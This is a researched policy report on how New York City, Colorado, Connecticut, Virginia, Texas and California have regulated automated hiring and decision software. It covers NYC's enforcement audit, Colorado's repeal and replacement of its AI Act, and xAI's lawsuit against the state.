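In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors had called 311, the city's information line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*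 reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department's website did not explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, and the department had never looked into why it received so few. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, puts the total at two complaints in two years.

The auditors also repeated the department's one attempt to look for violations without waiting for complaints. The department's staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department's staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office,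 which had agreed to help.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. They were therefore among the employers making the most visible effort to comply. A review of that group could find faulty audits but not employers that had skipped the audit altogether, so the auditors' figure of 17 does not show how many employers did so.

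The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since the department had barely looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check that companies renew their audits each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process to find violations without complaints, and it did not commit to a full investigation of the 17 cases.

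*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller's auditors concluded that it can act without a complaint. The law's text supports the auditors, since it allows the city's lawyers to go to court over violations and never mentions complaints. Getting information is the harder problem, because an employer's decision that its tool is exempt rests on internal hiring records, which reviewing a website cannot reveal.

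### A new commissioner

That reply came from the previous mayor's administration. Since January 2026 the department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given more money and staff to the department, which now has a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. It also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could show how much weight an employer really gives a score.

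Levine has emphasized enforcing existing city laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October. But hiring audits compete for staff with the other priorities WilmerHale describes, such as personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

The rules seem likely to stay the same for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned rules on matters from junk fees to self-storage but none on hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study using Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool, but the study covers only the tools' effects on the city's own employees, and the law leaves private employers' duties unchanged. A separate council bill to create an AI watchdog had seven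 sponsors by May, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

### Copies in other states

New Jersey legislators borrowed the council's first idea, from Cumbo's 2020 bill. Assembly Bill 4909, introduced in December 2022, would have banned the sale of hiring tools that lacked a recent bias audit and required sellers to include a yearly audit service. It lapsed when the legislative session ended in January 2024.

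Connecticut's SB 5 copied more of New York City's final law but left out the audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) traces its hiring provisions to laws such as New York City's. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees the tool's trade name and purpose, what personal data it analyzes and where the data come from. Earlier versions would also have required employers to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped that requirement. Illinois's frontier AI law does require an outside audit, though in a different field.

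Connecticut still gives employers a reason to test their software for bias, because a court or the state's human rights commission can consider whether they did so when someone brings a discrimination claim. Testing could therefore help an employer defend itself, whereas an honest audit in New York City mostly gives the employer's opponents material to use against it. But applicants in Connecticut will see less information, because employers can keep the results private unless someone sues.

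## Why did Colorado repeal its AI Act before it took effect?

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required companies to prevent bias in software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to measure bias in one kind of software but not to act on the result. The Colorado bill passed the House on May 8, 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Workforce Bulletin, an employment law blog, noted at the time that no other state had put such broad limits on private companies' use of AI. The legislature repealed the act two years later, 47 days before it was due to take effect.

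### What the 2024 act required

The act applied to high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. It defined "substantial factor" broadly, to include any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation that a company used as a basis for the decision. A landlord's AI ranking of tenants would have counted, and a chatbot's summary of a job candidate might have too.

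The act's central rule was a duty of care, which required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors a person or group because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could discriminate without intending to, as under Illinois's 2024 civil rights amendment.

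Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the Colorado General Assembly gave companies a way to show they had met it. If a company followed the act's specific requirements, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the requirements for an employer included a risk management program, an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification, and a public statement about the systems it used. A developer had to give its customers documentation of the risks, publish how it managed them, and alert the attorney general if it learned that its system had probably discriminated.

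The act also required a deployer to tell affected people that it was using a high-risk system. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to explain the main reasons and the system's role in the decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, later filed to challenge the act.

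### Two years of second thoughts

Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it. In a letter to the legislature that day, he wrote that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on the AI industry, and that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and competition. He also described the act as a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He urged lawmakers to improve it significantly before it took effect.

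On June 13, 2024, less than a month later, Polis published a joint letter with Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the act, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced it. They promised to "revise the new law" and reduce its unintended consequences. Companies now had good reason to delay spending on impact assessments, since the three people most responsible for the act had said its requirements would change.

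The promised changes proved hard to agree on. Rodriguez's amending bill, SB 25-318, failed in a Senate committee in May 2025. Polis and Weiser, joined by a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, then asked the legislature to postpone the act until January 2027 so that negotiators could find a version that would not drive business out of the state. The session ended without a postponement. In August, Weiser called the law "really problematic", and Polis called lawmakers back for a special session, partly to fix it. Lawmakers only moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

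The version that finally passed came from a working group that Polis had formed. The group published its proposal in March 2026, but nobody had introduced a bill by April 9, when xAI sued, and the session was due to end in the second week of May. Without a new law, the original act would have taken effect on June 30.

Rodriguez finally introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it within two weeks. Three representatives who had sponsored the 2024 act also sponsored this replacement.

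Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to industry pressure and to xAI's lawsuit, which the Justice Department had joined a week before the bill appeared. The lawsuit may explain some of the speed, but it explains less about the content, because the working group had published its proposal before xAI sued. By then, Polis and Weiser had been asking for a less burdensome law for nearly two years. Because the old law had been repeatedly delayed, no company or applicant had experience with it that might have led them to defend it.

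### What the 2026 act kept and dropped

SB 26-189 regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of the old act's high-risk AI systems. ADMT is software that processes personal data to produce output such as scores, rankings or recommendations about a person. The main duties that the new act dropped were among the most controversial parts of the old one, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

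| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Fields | Education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same, without legal services |
| People protected | Colorado residents | Colorado residents, plus anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado |
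| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; older discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management program | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a modification | None |
| Developer's documentation | Given to deployers, with a public summary of how the developer manages discrimination risks | Given to deployers only: intended and harmful uses, training data categories, known limitations, instructions |
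| Reports to the attorney general | Required on discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice of use | Required | Required, but a public posting or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role; details of the tool and data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
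| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations and followed a recognized risk framework | 60-day cure period until 2030 |
| Who pays for discrimination | Not addressed | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer |

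The old act already included the rights to correction and human review that summaries of the new act often present as new. The new act's actual additions are smaller: it gives rights to people from other states who apply for jobs in Colorado, and it sets a deadline for deployers to write to people they turn down. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, points out that the state's general privacy law mostly excludes job applicants and employees, so without either AI act they would have no comparable right to correct their data.

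The 2026 act also has a long list of exceptions. Insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms automatically comply in their insurance business, and hospitals are exempt from most duties toward patients. The hospital exemption does not cover hiring, so the act still protects a nurse whose job application a hospital rejects.

### One applicant under both laws

Suppose a woman applies to be a dispatcher at a trucking company in Denver. The company uses a vendor's software to score 400 applicants, and its recruiter interviews the top 40. The software ranks her 212th because it marks down every applicant with an employment gap and has misread the dates on her résumé as showing a three-year gap. The penalty for gaps hurts women more often than men because more women have taken time off to raise children.

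Under the 2024 act, the companies would have had duties before she applied. Discrimination through career gaps is a familiar problem, so the vendor could hardly have called it unforeseeable. The trucking company would have had to assess the software for such risks each year, although the act exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees on certain conditions. If the assessment had shown that the software ranked women lower, the company would have had to address the problem or risk breaching its duty of care. She might then have reached the interview without knowing about the assessment.

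That is the best case, because the company did not have to publish its assessment, and a careless one could have missed the problem. New York City's experience suggests that many employers would have done as little as they could. But Colorado's attorney general could have demanded the assessments, and an employer could not have avoided the duty by staying quiet about its software.

The 2026 act doesn't require anyone to look for the problem in advance. The applicant sees a notice on the job page that the company uses ADMT. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company must send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it, with instructions for finding out more. If she asks, she learns the product's name and developer and what personal data it used, provided the vendor has passed that information on. She can then find the false gap and have it corrected.

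She can also ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to override the decision, must consider primary evidence such as the résumé, and must not simply defer to the score. A reviewer who reads the correct dates might well invite her to an interview. But the company must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not define what reconsideration means if the company has already filled the job.

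The penalty for career gaps would remain after all of this. She can correct a date but not a score, and a woman with a real gap would have nothing to correct. Her remaining option is to sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. SB 26-189 helps her there by providing that both the employer and the vendor may be liable, and by voiding contract terms that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that developers are not liable when a customer uses a tool in a way they did not intend. To win, she would probably need figures on how the software ranked other women. The 2024 act would have given the company a reason to compile them, but now she would have to get the raw data through a lawsuit.

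### xAI's lawsuit

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under four parts of the Constitution.

xAI's main argument was about free speech. Its complaint treats Grok's answers as the company's own expression, and argues that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to change them to suit the state's views on race. As evidence that Colorado was taking sides, it pointed to an exemption in the definition of algorithmic discrimination for uses intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The complaint's quotation is selective. The exemption covered systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those ends, so an employer could use one to recruit more widely but not to favor a group when scoring candidates.

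xAI based its equal protection claim on the same exemption, arguing that Colorado had written discrimination into law without sufficient justification. It also argued that the act was unconstitutionally vague because it did not properly define terms such as "historical discrimination" and left their meaning to the attorney general, the only person who could enforce the act.

xAI also argued that the act violated the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden trade with other states. The act protected any Colorado resident, wherever the AI system or the company was. xAI, a Nevada company with its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado, said the state was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, and that the burden on national commerce far outweighed any local benefit.

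To sue, xAI had to show that the act would apply to it. It argued that Grok was a high-risk AI system because personnel managers can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up loan approvals. That was open to dispute, because the duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and it is not obvious what those are for a general-purpose chatbot.

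The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. A December 2025 executive order had directed it to challenge state AI laws. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a court must admit the federal government to an equal protection case if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The department argued that employers who must monitor results and correct disparities will adjust their software group by group until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

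The argument identifies a real problem, but any law under which unequal results can lead to liability, whether or not it concerns AI, gives companies some reason to track results for each group. The 2024 act required reasonable care and did not require equal results, but an employer worried about liability might have aimed for them anyway. No court has ruled on the point in this case because the parties stopped litigating almost as soon as the government joined.

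The 2026 act dropped the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity, which were the main targets of xAI's speech and equal protection claims. xAI could still argue that the notices and documentation are compelled speech, that "materially influence" is vague, or that the act reaches too far outside Colorado.

To challenge the new act, xAI may first have to show again that it is affected. The act excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. xAI could probably put Grok outside the act by adopting such terms, but it would have to give up the résumé-screening and lending customers that its complaint describes.

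### What the court ordered

On April 24, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend the case and agreed that he would not enforce the old act for the time being. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a revised version of their agreement on April 27.

The resulting order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations of the 2024 act or of any law from the same session that amends or replaces it. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming motion for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, so it equally protects companies that are not parties to the case.

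The order requires xAI to file that motion within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" to implement the old law or its replacement. Law firms have disagreed about the deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine gave it as June 11, 2026, 28 days after Polis signed the new act, but the firm's quotation from the order omits the words about rulemaking. The court docket supports the order's plain wording. By November 16, xAI had filed no motion, and nobody had told the court that it was late. The only docket entry since April records a lawyer's withdrawal.

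### The fight over the rules

The attorney general's draft rules of August 11 therefore matter for the lawsuit as well as for companies trying to comply. Their biggest choice was how to define "materially influence", and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two versions. Both presume that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the outcome was consistent with it and the decision-maker either saw it or used it to screen what they saw. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, advised clients to expect the act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

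The versions differ in how a company can overcome the presumption. Under Standard 1, the act covers a score unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. An employer could show, for example, that the recruiter recorded an opinion before seeing the score or made a decision that went against it. Standard 2 exempts a score that was not "a substantial factor". A company can make that case by showing that a knowledgeable recruiter with decision-making authority independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the outcome. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, judged that companies would find it easier to escape the act under Standard 2.

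The trucking company would be covered under either version if its recruiter read only the top 40 applications, because the software had decided which ones a person would see. If the recruiter instead skimmed all 400 résumés with the scores beside them, the company would need something like a record made before the scores appeared to avoid coverage under Standard 1. Under Standard 2, it could argue that the recruiter knew the job, read the résumés and relied mostly on them. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would have no right to an explanation, a correction or a review, and no way to check the company's account. New York City's rules created the same problem.

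The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft dated October 6, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Standard 2 brings back the 2024 act's "substantial factor" test through the rules.

The Chamber still wanted the presumption narrowed. Crenshaw objected that it confuses correlation with causation, because the act automatically covers a trained reviewer who agrees with the software for good reasons of their own. That criticism is fair if the presumption is taken alone, but the company can rebut the presumption and holds the records that would show how the reviewer decided. If applicants or the attorney general had the burden of proof instead, few could meet it.

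Other parts of the draft would give rejected applicants more than the 2026 act itself does. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* explains that the August version would require companies to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. The 2024 act required this, but the 2026 act does not mention it. The August version would also require developers to disclose their testing, which would restore a little of the 2024 act's emphasis on prevention, though a duty to disclose tests is weaker than a duty to fix the problems they find.

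Business groups opposed several of these additions. The October draft would require a deployer to name the specific data brokers, schools or former employers that supplied its information, and to disclose a person's final score or rank on request. The Chamber asked to name only categories of sources, and warned that disclosing scores could help people work out how a proprietary model operates. Its concern about fraud is reasonable for credit and identity checks, but a category is of little use to a job applicant. If an employer rejected her because of a broker's false record, she needs to know which broker to contact before another employer rejects her for the same reason.

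Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups at the October 26 hearing also complained about possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. EPIC testified at the hearing, and the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay submitted written comments. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer, Kara Williams, warned that many of them would still let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The duty to prevent discrimination was no longer under discussion, and consumer groups and businesses were arguing over how much an applicant should learn after a rejection.

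### January 2027

The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules by late November. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on November 20, described Colorado's coming duties from the statute and mentioned no final rules. The lack of a motion from xAI is consistent with this. The rules are due by January 1, 2027, and companies must begin to comply that day even if the rules are unfinished. Davis Polk wrote that the act would take effect then provided the rules were finished, but the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed contains no such condition.

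The state may be unable to enforce the act's notice and review duties for weeks or months, and nobody else can enforce them. If the attorney general adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI has until January 29 to file its motion. The state would then respond, and the court would need time to rule. The attorney general cannot act against a company for sending no notices during that period, even if xAI eventually loses. If the rules are late, xAI's deadline will be later too, and the bar on enforcement will last longer. The order also does not cover the possibility that xAI never files, in which case the state would presumably have to ask the court to lift the bar.

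Weiser's promise to focus on egregious and intentional violations may matter less than it seemed to at the hearing, because he leaves office in January 2027. His successor will take over the rules and the lawsuit, and will decide how strictly to enforce the law once the court allows it.

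## What happened to bills like Colorado's in other states?

Colorado's 2024 act came largely from a Connecticut bill, SB 2, that never became law. Byte Back traced the drafting to a working group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states, which Senator James Maroney of Connecticut led from the summer of 2023. The group met seven times to hear from AI experts and coordinate plans. Maroney and Colorado's Robert Rodriguez then drafted their bills together. Maroney filed SB 2 in early February 2024, and the bill Rodriguez filed on April 10 largely followed the version of SB 2 current at the time, with a few additions such as a power for the attorney general to write rules. *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that Rodriguez told a hearing that month he had worked with Maroney to create a path for other states.

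Some of the wording was even older. BSA (2024), a software trade group, wrote to Colorado's senators in support of impact assessments and asked them to keep the bill aligned with Connecticut's. On the day the committee received that letter, it also received testimony from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, which criticized the bill's origins. The group said that key parts matched, almost word for word, model legislation from Workday, which sells human resources software. It added that the Connecticut working group that helped shape SB 2 had included four representatives of AI companies and their trade groups but nobody from a union or civil rights organization. Business groups later attacked this model as too burdensome, although some of the largest software vendors had helped to write it.

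The table shows how much of the model, from the duty of care to the right of appeal, other states kept.

| Text | Decisions covered | Duty of care | Risk or impact assessment | Notice | Reasons, correction, appeal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 2094 | Many fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three | Vetoed March 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 2, as the Senate passed it in 2025 | Many fields, but not health care | No | No | Yes | All three | Died in the House |
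| Texas HB 149 | Any | No, but a ban on intentional discrimination | No | Only from state agencies and health care providers | None | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Finance, housing, education, jobs, health care | No | Yes | Yes | Explanation on request; opt-out or appeal | Duties on automated decisions start January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employment | No | No | Yes, from October 2027 | None | Partly in force |
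| California SB 947 | Firing and discipline | No | No | Yes | A person must corroborate some decisions | Signed September 30, 2026 |

### Connecticut's two failures

Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 on April 24, 2024, by 24 to 12, with Democrats for it and Republicans against. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, thought the bill premature and preferred a federal or multistate effort. Microsoft and IBM favored the bill, Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024).

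Connecticut House Speaker Matt Ritter did not want to hold a vote on a bill that Governor Lamont might veto, but he wanted Lamont to take responsibility for stopping it. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he told reporters. Lamont did, and the bill died on May 7. Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov’s veto threat* reported that the Colorado House gave preliminary approval to its own version that night. The two legislatures had similar texts and the same May 8 deadline. Colorado's Governor Polis also had doubts, but he had taken no public position before legislators there voted.

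Maroney tried again in 2025. The committee version of SB 2 kept the duty of care and impact assessments, required companies to review each system for discrimination at least once a year, and made developers of general-purpose models supply documentation to the companies using them. The bill reached the Senate floor in May, but Governor Lamont still opposed it. He told reporters he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut would be stricter than most states.

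Maroney then made a late-night deal with Republicans. Their amendment removed the duty of care, most duties on developers and deployers, and the rules for general-purpose models, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). Companies would still have had to notify people before a consequential decision, explain an adverse one, let them correct inaccurate data, and hear an appeal if the decision relied on that data.

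The amendment also deleted the term "algorithmic discrimination", although preventing such discrimination had been the main reason for the bill. Senator Gary Winfield, a member of the legislature's Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted yes but said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it" (CT Mirror, 2025). The vote was 32 to 4, with seven of the Senate's 11 Republicans in favor.

The compromise, which dropped the duty of care, won over most Republican senators but not Governor Lamont, who objected to Connecticut regulating businesses on its own at all. The revised bill was close to what Colorado would enact a year later. The House let it lapse at the June 4 deadline. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025), from the state's main business lobby, attributed the failure to strong opposition from employers and the Lamont administration.

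### What Connecticut enacted in 2026

Maroney's 2026 bill, SB 5, regulated particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and hiring software, and left most businesses alone. He also combined it with other bills, and the final version included parts of two that Governor Lamont had backed. One covered social media and chatbot use by young people, and the other proposed a "regulatory sandbox", a program to let companies test products under relaxed rules. CT Mirror (2026) saw the changes as an attempt to win the governor's support. A spokesperson for Lamont praised the bill for promoting safety "in specific use cases".

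Critics complained about the pace. Senator Rob Sampson said he had seen three or four complete rewrites in about 24 hours. The Senate still passed the bill 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House followed 131 to 17 on May 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). Lamont signed it on May 27. The headline of the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) mentioned children before AI regulation.

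The main part of the common model that SB 5 kept is the notice before a decision, and it applies only to jobs. A Hartford insurer that ranks job applicants with software will have to tell them so, but the hiring provisions do not cover a bank that scores loan applicants with similar software. The law gives people no right to reasons, correction or appeal. Marmor and colleagues point out that it also does not require risk assessments or use the phrase "algorithmic discrimination".

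A separate labor bill, SB 435, would have gone much further by giving employees human review of adverse decisions, requiring a yearly independent bias audit similar to New York City's, and letting workers sue. Its last recorded action was a favorable committee report on April 17, four days before the Senate took up SB 5, according to Legiplex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026). SB 5 included some of the labor committee's ideas on automated hiring, but not the audit or the right to sue.

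The definitions also became narrower. Under the 2025 bill, software was a "substantial factor" if its output could change a decision. The new law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires that the output "meaningfully alters the outcome". An employer could therefore argue that it would have rejected the same applicant without the software, and the applicant would have no way to test that claim.

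The start date also creates uncertainty. The notice duties cover an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and the law defines deploying as putting a tool into use. An employer that starts using its ranking software in September 2027 might claim it never has to send a notice. The state could reply that an employer deploys the software each time it scores somebody. That reading fits the law's purpose better, since the alternative would exempt most tools already in use.

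Only the attorney general can enforce the hiring provisions. For violations through the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give a company 60 days to correct the problem. The notice duties start in October 2027, so this option covers only their first three months, compared with three years under Colorado's new act.

Several parts of Connecticut's law took effect on October 1, 2026. An employer accused of discrimination can no longer defend itself by saying that software made the decision. Companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose any usage limits before a customer signs up. Employers that file the advance notice of mass layoffs required by federal law must tell the state whether AI or another technological change caused the layoffs (Scace, 2026, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*). Rules on companion chatbots take effect in January 2027.

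The act's section on frontier developers, also in force since October, protects whistleblowers. A developer above the usual compute threshold may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By January 1, 2027, developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also give those staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, which would be small for a company of that size, but a court can also order it to comply.

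### Virginia's veto

Virginia came closer than any other state to enacting Colorado's full model. HB 2094, sponsored by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, kept the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments, and rights to notice, reasons, correction and appeal. It would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

Legislators narrowed the reach of HB 2094. The bill covered a system only if the developer specifically intended it to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. The output also had to be the principal basis for the decision, so a bank could have stayed outside the law if a loan officer meaningfully considered the application as well as the score. The bill listed access to employment among its consequential decisions, but it protected only "consumers", a term that excluded anyone acting in an employment context. It could easily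 have left rejected job applicants unprotected.

The bill's penalties would have been lower than Colorado's, up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a willful one, compared with $20,000 there. Only the attorney general could have enforced it, and companies would have had 45 days to fix a violation.

Those concessions attracted few Republicans. Democrats held the House of Delegates by 51 seats to 49 and the Senate by 21 to 19, and the bill passed both chambers narrowly in February 2025, so its supporters had no realistic chance of overriding a veto.

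Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24. He argued in his veto message that the bill's rigid framework would cost Virginia jobs and investment, and would be hardest on small firms and startups without legal departments. He also wrote that laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers, and pointed to the AI standards he had set for state government by executive order.

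The objection about small firms has some merit for impact assessments, because one would cost a ten-person company more than a tenth of what it costs a hundred-person company. It applies less to a notice or a short explanation. The argument that existing law is enough is weaker. Discrimination law does apply when software makes the decision, but a rejected tenant who never learns about the software is unlikely to sue over it. The bill's notices and explanations would have made the older laws easier to use.

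### Texas and the intent test

Texas began with a draft as ambitious as Colorado's. In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. It would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to complete impact assessments. It would also have banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, in which an organization rates people on their behavior and treats them better or worse as a result.

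Capriglione himself replaced the draft in March 2025 with HB 149, which kept the name and several of the bans but dropped the duty of care and impact assessments for private companies. Most of the Colorado model was therefore gone before either chamber voted. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

HB 149 prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. The act also bans AI systems intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and limits what government agencies can do with AI. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for violations that a company could have fixed but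 did not, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for violations that cannot be fixed.

Suppose an apartment company in Houston uses software to screen 500 white and 500 Black applicants, and the software approves 300 of the white applicants (60 percent) and 180 of the Black applicants (36 percent). The software deducts points for any past eviction case, even one that a court dismissed, and landlords in this city have filed more of those cases against Black tenants. If the software had approved Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, 120 more of them would have been approved.

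Under Colorado's 2024 act, both the apartment company and the vendor would have had to take reasonable care to prevent this result, and the approval figures would have been evidence against them. Under Texas's HB 149, the attorney general would have to show that one of them wanted to exclude Black renters, so the ban would not apply if the company simply bought the software and left its settings alone. If a manager had sent an email saying he turned on the eviction setting to keep Black tenants out, the ban would apply, even though the software, the settings and the 120 lost approvals would be the same.

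The intent requirement therefore covers far fewer companies, and outsiders can't easily tell which ones. It also gives companies less reason to test their systems. HB 149 offers a defense to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, but a company with no discriminatory purpose has no violation to discover. If it tests anyway, a bad result would mainly help its opponents, as in New York City.

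There is a case for the Texas approach. A company can know whether it intends to discriminate, but it may not know in advance what result a court would find unjustified. The intent test also avoids the Justice Department's later objection to Colorado's act, which concerned adjusting software group by group. HB 149 leaves older law in place, and the Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case from Texas, that the federal Fair Housing Act allows claims based on discriminatory effects. But renters bringing such a claim would need the approval figures, and HB 149 does not even require the apartment company to tell them that it used software.

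### California's repeated bill

California's main bill on automated decisions developed alongside Colorado's. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced a first version in 2023, before Connecticut's SB 2 existed. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, also used the terms "consequential decision," "developer" and "deployer." It would have required impact assessments and notice to the people affected. If an assessment found that a tool was likely to discriminate, companies would have had to stop using it until they dealt with the problem.

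California's Assembly passed AB 2930 in May 2024, but Senate amendments in August removed housing, lending, health care and other fields, leaving only employment. Bauer-Kahan set the bill aside at the end of the session without a final vote.

Bauer-Kahan introduced another bill, AB 1018, in 2025, which again covered many fields. It replaced the impact assessments with evaluations of how well a system performed and whether its results differed between groups. It would have given people notice, an explanation of the decision, and a chance to correct errors and appeal. The Assembly passed it in June, and in September Bauer-Kahan postponed the Senate vote until 2026. The bill does not appear to have passed that year, as it was not among the AI laws that news outlets reported Governor Gavin Newsom signing at the September 30 deadline. The two-year session has since ended, so a supporter would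 have to introduce a new bill.

### Rules without a bill

Meanwhile, the California Privacy Protection Agency was writing its own rules. Voters created the agency through a 2020 ballot measure, which also required it to regulate people's rights over automated decision-making. The agency could adopt its rules without the approval of the legislature or governor, although both tried to influence the rules.

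The agency's November 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially" helped people make them. Business groups, some legislators and Newsom objected that it was too broad. In May 2025 the agency removed the second category, and state regulators approved the final version in September. The package took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to meet its requirements on automated decisions.

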